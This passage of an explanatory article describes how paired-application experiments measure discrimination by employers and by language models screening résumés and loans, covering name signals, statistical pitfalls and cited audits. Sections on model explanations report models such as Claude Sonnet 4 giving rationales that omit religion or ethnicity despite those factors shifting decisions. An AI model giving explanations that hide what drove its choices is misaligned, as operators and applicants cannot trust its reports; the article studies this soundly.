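Every gender gap in the three tasks favoured women, and every racial or ethnic gap favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have overcorrected, but they haven't tested this. Title VII also protects white and male applicants, but recruiters may be slower to suspect discrimination against them.

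### A loan application with one sentence changed

In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application from a man called Miguel Garcia, which differed only in a sentence about his religion. The model rejected one version because it considered his debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem. It approved the other because it decided that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason for either decision.

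Each explanation looks sound on its own because it cites only relevant factors, such as high debt for a refusal or good credit for an approval. A loan officer can confirm that the model quoted the ratio correctly, but can't tell from one response how much weight the model would have given the same ratio in another application. Participants in Rutte and colleagues' salary experiment had similar trouble judging the size of a difference.

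Across the whole set of pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. That difference is the evidence for the bias, because one pair, like a single swap of names, can't prove that religion changed the verdict.

In another example, a janitor named Andre Thompson applied for a loan and stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude said the income was suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved him. A careful loan officer might have accepted either argument. In this test, the model approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its responses to pairs of applications that received different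 decisions.

### Factors that the models did cite

Models' explanations still reveal a good deal. For six of the models in the hiring task (all except Grok), Arcuschin and colleagues tracked 540 combinations of a model and a factor. They set aside 354 because the model cited the factor too often, and found only 21 in which the factor had a significant influence but the model rarely cited it. They dropped some of the 354 before testing their effect, so not all of them necessarily changed decisions, but many did, and some of the effects were large. The models always cited living near the job, which raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points in one test, and a stated willingness to learn, which raised it by 18.

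A recruiter can use such explanations to find criteria that the employer never intended. In one hiring test, English proficiency raised interview rates by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. If the job doesn't require fluent English, this criterion is worth correcting, and it could also disadvantage applicants from particular countries.

How much an explanation reveals depends on the model and the task. In loan decisions, three models favoured proficient English but rarely cited it in their explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations were unusually explicit about demographics. In university admissions, it mentioned applicants' minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, versus 6.0% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes inferred race from a name and counted it in the applicant's favour as a contribution to diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's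 background and called it irrelevant.

Training a model to reason at length may not make it more open about its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a conventional model built on the same base. Each model rarely cited three of the factors that significantly affected its loan decisions. Each cited about 97% of such factors often enough for the search to exclude them.

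### What an explanation that never mentions race can show

Race may affect a model's decision even when the model's explanation doesn't mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested models' explanations of their answers to questions about social stereotypes. The researchers measured how much each detail of a question changed the answer, and compared this with how much the explanation implied that the detail mattered. The explanations consistently left out people's identity, whether its effect was large or small.

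The loan test suggests that an explanation that omits religion is only weak evidence that religion did not affect the decision. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of its responses to discordant pairs and omitted it in about 88%. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 10% chance that religion affected a particular decision. If the model omits religion 88% of the time when it mattered and every time it did not, an explanation without it lowers the officer's estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

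When a model's explanation doesn't mention a piece of information, that omission doesn't show whether the information affected its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts with invented labels attached. When the labels gave the texts' dates, swapping them shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. The models also never mentioned labels giving the author's gender, but those labels had no systematic effect on their choices.

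The reasons models write are somewhat related to what they decide. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning correlated with bias in the answers, though the correlations were mostly below 0.6. Researchers read 257 chains of thought for *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) and found that explicit statements of gender bias were only one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers. Some chains were logically correct but still led to a biased answer.

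If a model's explanation gives race as a reason for a decision, the operator should investigate, because race should not count. But the explanation doesn't show whether race affected the decision or by how much. If the explanation doesn't mention race, the operator can't conclude either that the applicant would have received the same decision under another name or that the explanation is deceptive.

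### Whether accurate explanations would be enough

Even an accurate explanation of a decision may not help its reader. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with predictions from a simple statistical model biased against women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each detail of the application had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers could calculate these contributions directly because the model was simple.

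The chart helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender itself, but not when it marked down applicants from women's colleges. In both cases, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who didn't, perhaps because the charts made the model's predictions easier to justify. With the college-based model, participants who saw the charts made fairer decisions only after the researchers told them that the model was biased and that details such as a college could stand in for gender.

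A screening model's explanation could accurately cite an applicant's college as a strength or weakness, yet not reveal possible discrimination because it leaves out who usually studies there. Explanations can also be unequal when the verdicts are the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical white man and Black woman with identical qualifications who are both rejected. The man is told which experience he lacks and encouraged to apply again, while the woman gets a single dismissive sentence.

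Recruiters can still use explanations to catch misread résumés and irrelevant criteria, and to decide what to test. If a model seems to penalize career gaps in women but not in men, a recruiter can check by submitting the same résumés many times under both men's and women's names.

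## How a paired-application experiment works

Social scientists were swapping the names on job applications long before language models existed. A researcher chooses real vacancies, writes applications of equal merit, randomly decides which ones carry which group's names, sends them, and counts the invitations each group receives. If employers ignore the names, both groups should be invited at about the same rate. Researchers took several decades to work out the details of this method, most of which also apply to tests of models.

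### Actors and letters

In 1966 the British research institute Political and Economic Planning sent professional actors to ask for work at 40 firms. A West Indian or Asian actor went first, then a white Hungarian, then a white Englishman, all with matching qualifications. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002), explain that the Englishman went last so that he would lose out if the firm filled the job between visits, and the test couldn't overstate discrimination against the others. The Hungarian's results helped to distinguish hostility to foreigners from hostility based on skin colour.

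The Englishman found jobs available at 30 of the firms. Of these, 27 discriminated against the West Indian or Asian actor and 13 against the Hungarian. NZPA-Reuter's *Widespread Race Prejudice Found In U.K* gave the same figures in April 1967, and W. W. Daniel published a book on the research in 1968. *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market* (Heath, 2019) counts positive responses differently (15 for the Englishman, 10 for the Hungarian and 1 for the West Indian or Asian actor), but the ranking is the same. Immigrants had already accused many of the firms of discrimination, so the tests supported their complaints but did not show how common discrimination was in Britain. According to Heath, the evidence helped persuade the government to extend the law to employment in 1968.

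A comparison between actors is hard to defend because two people differ in many ways besides race, and a tester who expects discrimination may unintentionally behave differently. In a later American study, the testers' training even included an introduction to employment discrimination.

Jowell and Prescott-Clarke (1970) used letters instead of actors. They answered advertisements for white-collar jobs in four regions of England with two applications each, one from a white applicant born in Britain and one from an applicant of Asian, West Indian, Cypriot or Australian origin. Because identical letters would have revealed the experiment, the researchers wrote different ones and alternated them between the groups so that neither group would benefit from having the better letter.

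Riach and Rich report that in 26 pairs, the employer invited the British applicant, the Asian applicant or both. Fourteen of these employers invited only the British applicant and one invited only the Asian applicant. In the 27 corresponding pairs with a West Indian applicant, four employers invited only the British applicant and one invited only the West Indian applicant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the pairs with an Australian applicant, one employer invited only the British applicant and none invited only the Australian.

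Some employers prefer one of two equal applicants for no particular reason, so Riach and Rich recommend subtracting the cases where employers favour the minority applicant from those where they favour the majority applicant. For the Asian applicants, that leaves 13 cases out of 26, or 50%.

### A random name on every résumé

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan used the method on a much larger scale. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they went through the Sunday job ads in the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service work. They excluded ads that asked applicants to call or appear in person.

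The researchers started with real résumés that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group, and added a few merits, such as volunteering or a foreign language, to the stronger ones. To protect the original owners, they used Boston résumés to apply for jobs in Chicago and vice versa, replacing the schools and workplaces with comparable local ones.

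The researchers sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, in response to most advertisements. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry names common among Black Americans and rare among white Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. The other two received names with the opposite pattern, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers faxed most of the applications and waited for employers to leave a message. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own telephone number, and the researchers identified the job from the content of the message.

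Each group of names appeared on 2,435 résumés. Résumés with white names received 235 callbacks (9.65%) and those with Black names received 157 (6.45%), a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. An additional year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a white name raised it as much as roughly eight more years of experience.

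Surveys of real workers can't isolate the effect of race because, even after a statistician adjusts for schooling and experience, the employer may have seen something that the survey didn't record. Assigning names to résumés at random avoids this problem. One résumé in a pair may still be better than the other, but over thousands of applications such differences favour each group about equally often. Researchers can calculate how large a gap the remaining chance differences could plausibly produce. Randomisation doesn't show what employers infer from a name, which may suggest social class as well as race.

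### Counting the employers who call nobody

Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared the responses within each of their 1,323 advertisements.

| Response to the advertisement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No callbacks | 1,103 | 83.4% |
| Equal numbers of Black and white names called back | 63 | 4.8% |
| More white names called back | 111 | 8.4% |
| More Black names called back | 46 | 3.5% |

Someone who saw only one of the 46 employers in the last row might have concluded that the labour market favoured Black applicants. The opposite pattern appears only when the results from all the advertisements are combined.

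Researchers disagree about how to count employers who called nobody. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation that ran several tests with live applicants, counted these cases as equal treatment. Riach and Rich argue that they contain no information, because an employer may reject everyone before race can make a difference, for instance if the job is already filled. White names came out ahead in 65 more advertisements than Black names did, and excluding the employers who called nobody raises that gap from 4.9% of advertisements to 30%. The same choice arises with a screening model that rejects nearly everyone, so an auditor should report all four counts.

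### Eighty-three thousand applications to 108 companies

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent only a few résumés to each employer, so they could measure the average gap but learn little about particular companies. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), chose 108 large companies in advance and applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties. This prevented a single prejudiced manager or an unusual local labour market from dominating a company's result.

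The researchers planned to send each job eight applications over several days, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. After the first round, their software submitted most of the applications, filling in the companies' online forms, attaching a résumé and answering any personality test well enough to pass. The experiment ran from late 2019 into 2021, with a break during the pandemic, and produced 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

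Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The rate for white names was 9% higher than the rate for Black names, compared with 50% higher in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The relative difference was smaller mainly because these employers contacted far more applicants of both races. A headline that gives only the relative difference therefore makes the two results look further apart than the percentage-point gaps do.

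Kline and colleagues also estimated how much the companies differed. The measured gaps would vary by chance even if every company had the same true gap, so they calculated how much variation chance should produce and subtracted it from the total. The remaining standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as likely discriminators, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations among those it identifies to 5%.

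The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gaps cancelled out in the average. An audit that pools many employers or prompts can miss discrimination for the same reason.

The gaps were similar regardless of which outside software ran a company's hiring website. Kline and colleagues therefore doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies, though they collected their data before employers widely used large language models.

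### The same résumé can flatter one group

Assigning names at random makes the two groups of applications equal on paper. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that this may not be enough, because employers may see one group as more variable than the other. Heckman argued in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that an experiment can then find discrimination where there is none or hide it where it exists. Neumark expresses the argument as a mathematical model in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

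Suppose an employer gives each résumé a score, then adds or subtracts points based on an impression of qualities the résumé doesn't show, such as reliability. Anyone whose total exceeds 70 gets a callback. These adjustments average zero in both groups and follow a bell curve, but their standard deviation is 10 points for group A and 5 points for group B. The researcher sends résumés that all have the same score.

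| Résumé score | Callback rate, group A | Callback rate, group B | Group B if the employer also deducts 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

With a résumé score of 60, an applicant needs an impression worth more than 10 points for a callback. Such impressions are fairly common in group A and rare in group B, so group B's callback rate is 13.6 percentage points lower even though the employer deducts nothing. With a score of 80, only a very bad impression prevents a callback, and group B's rate is higher by the same margin. The last column shows an employer who deducts points from group B out of prejudice. If the researcher sends this employer only résumés with a score of 80, the two groups' callback rates are identical and the experiment does not detect the prejudice.

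Heckman and Siegelman define discrimination as the deduction, so for them the gap in the top row, where the employer deducts nothing, is a false alarm. But if only the name differs and the callback rate falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, the name has changed the outcome. That is disparate treatment under the counterfactual definition, and Kline and colleagues also set out to measure disparate treatment whatever its motive. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer prejudice from a gap, or to apply a result from one level of qualifications to another. It also means that a gap of zero at one level doesn't rule out discrimination by the employer.

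Riach and Rich consider the objection unproven until someone names the unobserved qualities. They ask, for example, which qualities could explain why an experiment found discrimination against women in expensive restaurants but not in cheaper ones. Under the threshold model, one possible answer is that expensive restaurants may have a higher pass mark, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

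Neumark's correction requires résumés of more than one quality. Under a bell curve, each callback rate corresponds to the typical applicant's distance from the pass mark in standard deviations. A rate of 15.9% means one standard deviation below the mark, 84.1% means one above, and 0.1% means about three below. In the example with the deduction, raising the résumé score from 60 to 80 moves group A up by two standard deviations (from −1 to +1) and group B up by four (from −3 to +1).

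If those 20 points count equally for both groups, one standard deviation must be 10 points in group A and 5 in group B. The typical applicant with the weaker résumé is therefore 10 points short of the pass mark in group A and 15 points short in group B, so the hidden deduction is 5 points.

The calculation assumes that the bell curve applies, that employers use something like a pass mark, and that the extra qualifications count equally for both groups. The last assumption may not hold. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. If this contrast wasn't chance, employers' impressions of Black applicants may have varied more, or employers may have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications. Neumark's method assumes the first explanation. A researcher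 who varies several qualifications can partly check this by testing whether each one implies the same ratio of standard deviations.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing held up, but in the labour market just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate can lose significance without becoming small, because the correction has to estimate an extra quantity and may be less precise. Still, these results are a good reason to send résumés of varied quality in any new study.

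### From a callback to a job

A callback is only an invitation to continue in the hiring process, and Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they couldn't measure job offers or pay. Kline and colleagues add that an employer may discriminate only at a later stage, or only among applicants with better or worse qualifications than the fictitious ones.

Tests that continue to the interview stage suggest that much hiring discrimination happens early. In the 1990s the International Labour Office, a United Nations agency, organised experiments in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain in which pairs of young men applied by telephone and attended interviews if invited. Riach and Rich report that the initial stage accounted for nearly 90% of the net discrimination in three of the countries and about two-thirds in Germany. But each test ended when an employer rejected one of the pair, so nobody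 knows how the rejected men would have fared at interview.

Many people also find work through friends and relatives instead of advertisements. Correspondence studies can't test that route, so they may understate or overstate Black Americans' overall disadvantage in finding work. Black Americans may have less access to such contacts, or employers who hire through them may discriminate less than employers who advertise.

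Heckman also argues that researchers apply to a sample of firms, whereas real applicants can learn to avoid the ones that turn them away. The average gap across all vacancies may therefore overstate how much discrimination harms a typical worker. Kline and colleagues' finding that a few companies account for much of the gap makes this more plausible, although applicants have to know which companies to avoid.

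### Testing a model instead of an employer

A model can judge the same résumé under both names, so the researcher doesn't have to average out differences in résumé quality. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher can submit each version many times to estimate that version's probability of success.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They submitted the resulting 6,408 applications to eight models. Because an applicant might mention a husband or quote a pupil who called her "Ms.", the researchers changed pronouns, titles and colleges as well as names, and removed other clues that might contradict the new identity.

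They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time, though some weaker models refused or wrote nonsense. Bertrand and Mullainathan had similarly checked their names by asking people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one.

Gaebler and colleagues could also have a model repeat its decisions under different conditions, which nobody could ask 1,300 employers to do. They reworded the prompt by having another model translate it into a foreign language and back. In another version, they replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5, the only model they used for these checks, still gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings.

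Testing a model is also far cheaper than testing employers. Kline and colleagues needed more than a year, specially written software and a team of volunteers. Someone testing a model pays a small fee for each request, and doesn't have to deceive employers or waste their time.

Heckman and Siegelman's objection also becomes easier to address. A researcher can submit weak, average and strong résumés under both names and measure the gap at each level. If the model gives ratings, the researcher can also see how widely they vary and try every possible cut-off. The cut-off also mattered when Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants' original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least the second-highest rating. The pool was too small to measure these differences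 precisely.

Operators can run a swap test themselves. Suppose a company takes 500 past applications and submits each one under a man's name and a woman's name, changing the pronouns to match and keeping the prompt the same. The model gives both versions the same verdict in 430 cases. It advances 41 applications only under the man's name and 29 only under the woman's name. The callback gap is (41 − 29) ÷ 500, or 2.4 percentage points. A split of 41 to 29 could easily be due to chance, so the company would need more applications or repeated runs before drawing a conclusion.

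Outside researchers rarely have the employer's actual prompt, and even an operator has to repeat the test when the prompt or the model changes. Gaebler and colleagues recommend a separate audit for each use because the result may depend on the task and the applicants.

The choice of applications can make the measured gap smaller or larger. A name is most likely to change the decision on a borderline résumé, because the model will advance an outstanding one and reject a hopeless one whatever the name. If few of the researcher's résumés are borderline and many of the employer's are, the audit will understate the gap in the employer's hiring. An operator can avoid this problem by using a random sample of its own past applications.

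A swap test also measures only the model's output. A recruiter may then follow the recommendation, overrule it or never open the files of low-rated applicants. Correspondence studies of employers record how the whole company responds to applications, including the effect of any software it uses. Sending fictitious applications to a company that screens with a language model would test the model and the recruiter together, but a gap in callbacks wouldn't show which of them caused it.

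## What a name signals

In a paired-application experiment, any conclusion about race or sex depends on what the name suggests to the person or model reading it. A name signal is a name that researchers choose because readers associate it with a race, ethnicity or gender. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race. Researchers had tested the names on people in fewer than one in five of these studies, and had reused names from an earlier list in more than a third.

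### Birth records, surveys and name lists

Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then surveyed people on the street in Chicago, 30 for each name, and dropped the names that people didn't associate with the expected group. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people didn't think of them as Black names.

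Birth records can also mislead because there are two ways to measure how "Black" a name is. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used California births from 1961 to 2000 to calculate an index. If b is the share of Black babies who receive a name and w is the share of white babies who receive it, the index is 100 × b/(b + w). A name that is four times as common among Black babies scores 80. The percentage of people with the name who are Black also depends on the size of each group. It is 80% where the two groups are equal in size, but only 41% where 15 babies in 100 are Black and 85 are white. An employer who judges by the people they have met may therefore read the same name differently in different places. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, make this point about surnames.

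Surveys measure perception directly. Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans to type the race or ethnicity they associated with each of 20 first names, some of which came with a surname. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database that other researchers can use instead of running their own survey. It gives the perceived race of 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and rates 336 of the first names on 26 other characteristics. The ratings on these characteristics vary widely even among names that suggest the same race and gender.

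A third approach is to choose names with a statistical model. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, describe drawing 100,000 real names from North Carolina's voter file and training a model to predict each person's race and gender from their name. For each of their eight groups, they kept the 20 full names the model was most certain about. These names signal race and gender clearly, but they are not typical.

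### How weak recognition shrinks a gap

In Gaddis's survey, people identified Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time when shown no surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically white one. Rates varied widely by name. With a Black surname, more than 95% of people identified Tanisha and DaShawn as Black, but fewer than 65% identified Bria and Lyric as Black. Gaddis calls names identified less than 75% of the time poor choices for an experiment and those identified more than 90% of the time very good ones.

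These are rules of thumb, and whether recognition matters depends on the question. An auditor studying how employers treat applicants they believe to be Black needs to know what employers infer from a name like Bria, but doesn't need to know this to find out whether applicants called Bria lose interviews.

Suppose employers call back 10% of the applicants they take to be white and 7% of those they take to be Black, a true gap of 3 percentage points. If 75% of employers read the study's Black names as Black and the rest read them as white, the callback rate for those names is 0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 10%, or 7.75%, and the measured gap is 2.25 points. In general, if a share p of employers read the Black names as Black and a share q wrongly read the white names as Black, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (p − q). The smaller p − q is, the easier it is to miss real discrimination, though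 no particular share makes a study valid or invalid.

Gaddis suspects that this has happened. Three research teams studied similar questions about credentials and race at about the same time and in many of the same cities. Darolia and colleagues, the team that found no racial discrimination, signalled a Black applicant with a generic or white first name and a Black surname. In Gaddis's survey, people still read such combinations as white 67.9% of the time, so they could have read them as Black at most about 32% of the time. At that rate, a true gap of 3 points would appear as less than 1 point. The three studies differed in other ways, so weak signals may not fully explain their different results.

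An auditor can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by p − q, but the estimate is rough. Dividing magnifies the margin of error by the same factor as the gap. The estimate also relies on the assumption that recruiters notice race as often as survey respondents who have just been asked about it.

### Class, age and origin

A name can suggest social class as well as race. In the New York birth records that Gaddis used, about 92% of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, and so did about 92% of boys named Jabari. But 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. People recognised Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the least educated mothers favoured them, and 59.5% of the time when the most educated mothers did. A researcher who picks names only for how easily people recognise them as Black will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest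 a poor family.

To address the objection that employers were reacting to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks with mothers' education for names within each race. Names whose bearers had better-educated mothers did not receive more callbacks. For example, Aisha received callbacks 2.2% of the time and Latonya 9.1%, although 77% of Aishas' mothers had finished high school and only 31% of Latonyas' had. The correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, though never statistically significant. With about 200 applications for each woman's name and 70 for each man's, the test could have missed a moderate class effect.

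The test also assumes that employers know which names educated mothers choose. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) doubted this and asked people directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. Across five surveys, 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 full names. They expected people with Black and Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey, the researchers also stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed Black names lower, but the difference shrank considerably when the degree came from an Ivy League university. A résumé lists degrees and jobs, so the class signal is probably weaker in hiring than in a survey that gives only a name and asks about class.

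Age is another confound. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. The average birth year of people with a given name poorly predicts how old the name sounds. An audit that carelessly pairs Gary with Jayden could therefore measure a preference about age.

Names can also suggest that a person is foreign or belongs to a particular religion. An applicant called Mohammed may not get an interview because the employer dislikes Muslims, assumes he is an immigrant, or both. The French study separated religion from foreign origin by comparing Muslim and Christian applicants who were all of Senegalese origin.

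Crabtree and colleagues describe two ways to treat the social class that a name suggests. One is to treat class as a confound, so researchers should choose Black and white names that suggest the same class. The other is to treat assumptions about class as part of how racial discrimination works, so removing them would remove some of what the study is meant to measure. They think neither view is always right, and recommend that researchers decide in advance which effect they want and then test whether their names produce it.

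### Whether a proxy is a defence

An employer might admit to rejecting applicants named Lakisha and explain that the name suggested a poor background. Fryer and Levitt found that a distinctively Black name predicts facts about a person's family that may be related to productivity, even after controlling for what a résumé normally contains. They argue that screening by name could therefore be efficient for the employer, "albeit illegal".

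US case law gives some support to that last remark. In *El-Hakem v. BJY*, an employee sued because his employer persistently called him by a nickname. The employer argued that race discrimination must involve physical or genetically determined characteristics. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, because ethnic characteristics include more than skin colour and "names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity" (quoted on vLex). FindLaw's *El-Hakem v. BJY Inc* (2005) records that the court let the jury's finding of intentional discrimination stand. The case was about a workplace nickname and a different civil rights statute from Title VII, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a screening model. Courts have also rejected some claims about traits they considered a matter of choice, such as which language a bilingual employee speaks at work, though applicants rarely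 choose their own names.

Fryer and Levitt also found no compelling evidence that a distinctively Black name harms a person's life after accounting for family background. They reconcile this with the callback studies by noting that a prejudiced employer will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, so a white-sounding name may get a Black applicant an interview but not the job. Their argument is about how a name affects a person over a lifetime, and the employer they describe still discriminates by race.

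### What a handful of names can represent

Most Black Americans don't have the kind of name these studies use. Gaddis calculates that 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a first name that was more common among children of Black mothers than among children of white mothers. A study of distinctive names may therefore give an inaccurate picture of how employers treat Black applicants with other names.

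Names within a group can also differ from one another. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callback rates among white men's names ran from 5.9% for Todd to 15.9% for Brad. Chance could readily explain the differences within every group except Black women's names. But if individual names do have their own effects, a study with two names per group may measure the difference between Todd and Jamal instead of the difference between white and Black applicants.

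Statisticians deal with this by treating the names as a random sample from all the names that could signal the group. Suppose a researcher collects 50,000 decisions per group from a screening model that advances about 40% of applicants, and the true rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance of the estimated gap then has two parts. One comes from the limited number of decisions and falls as the researcher collects more. The other is 2 × 2²/k, where k is the number of names per group, and it falls only if the researcher adds names.

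| Names per group | Margin of error for these names only (points) | Margin of error for names of this kind in general (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.6 | ±4.0 |
| 5 | ±0.6 | ±2.6 |
| 20 | ±0.6 | ±1.4 |
| 50 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 |

With two names per group, a measured gap of 3 points would be overwhelming evidence about those four names but weak evidence about people with other names. The last column is a little optimistic for the smallest samples, because a researcher has to estimate how much names vary using only the few names in the study.

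Names may vary less than this in practice. When Gaebler and colleagues reanalysed their results in this way, with 20 names per group, the effects of particular names were small and the differences between groups barely changed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also allowed for variation between names, but used only five for each combination of race and sex, a limit its authors acknowledge.

### Whether models read the same signals

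The models that Gaebler and colleagues tested usually identified the intended race and sex from full names, pronouns and titles. First names alone may be a much weaker signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of indicating that a chatbot's user was Black or white: stating the user's race, giving the user's first name, placing earlier conversations with a person of that race before the question, and rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English. They then asked the models to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often two of the models classified the user as Black when the prompt was meant to indicate a Black user.

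| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three name lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

A third model, OLMo 2 7B, identified the user as white for practically every cue except an outright statement. In Gaddis's survey, people recognised Black first names without surnames 75% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the names differed and the models may have chosen "unknown" as a cautious default. Gaebler and colleagues' test also differed in more than the surname, since it used the clearest names they could find and presented them with a whole application.

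A model can react to a cue without naming the group, so the formula for weak recognition doesn't suit these percentages. The formula assumes that a cue works only through the race the reader perceives, which is doubtful even for people and was wrong for OLMo. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models.

Tonneau and colleagues' main experiment used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. For each question, they measured how far a racial cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, and then correlated these shifts across questions for pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern. Different lists of Black names produced nearly identical patterns (0.99), and names agreed fairly well with explicit statements of race (0.84). Dialect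 agreed poorly with the other cues (about 0.49). The type of cue mattered more than the race it indicated, since Black and white versions of the same cue were much more alike (0.98) than different cues for the same race (0.66).

The choice of cue could even change which group appeared to be favoured. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, both by statistically significant margins. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues on the direction of bias about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, and with so many prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Names mostly produced ratios close to equality. The study concerned advice to users, so its exact figures don't apply to hiring.

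Dialect has a longer history in this research. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues as showing that models make covertly racist decisions from dialect alone. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites the same study as finding that models respond more kindly when a prompt states a person's group than when it conveys the group indirectly. But rewriting a sentence in another dialect also changes its grammar and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, so some of the apparent response to race may be a response to style.

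If models answer more carefully when a prompt mentions race, names should reveal bias that explicit labels hide. Young and Matthews tested this with four models that assessed patients in pain. With either cue, no difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Explicit labels don't always produce careful answers. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose profiles stated their race or gender. The models gave non-white candidates much lower ratings when the job advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", and the researchers concluded that the stated label was the main cause.

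None of these studies cleanly compared names with pronouns. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns together, and Karvonen and Marks changed names and pronouns together, so neither team can say how much each cue contributed. In the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, the size of Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women varied with how the researchers signalled sex.

### Clues that remain when the name is gone

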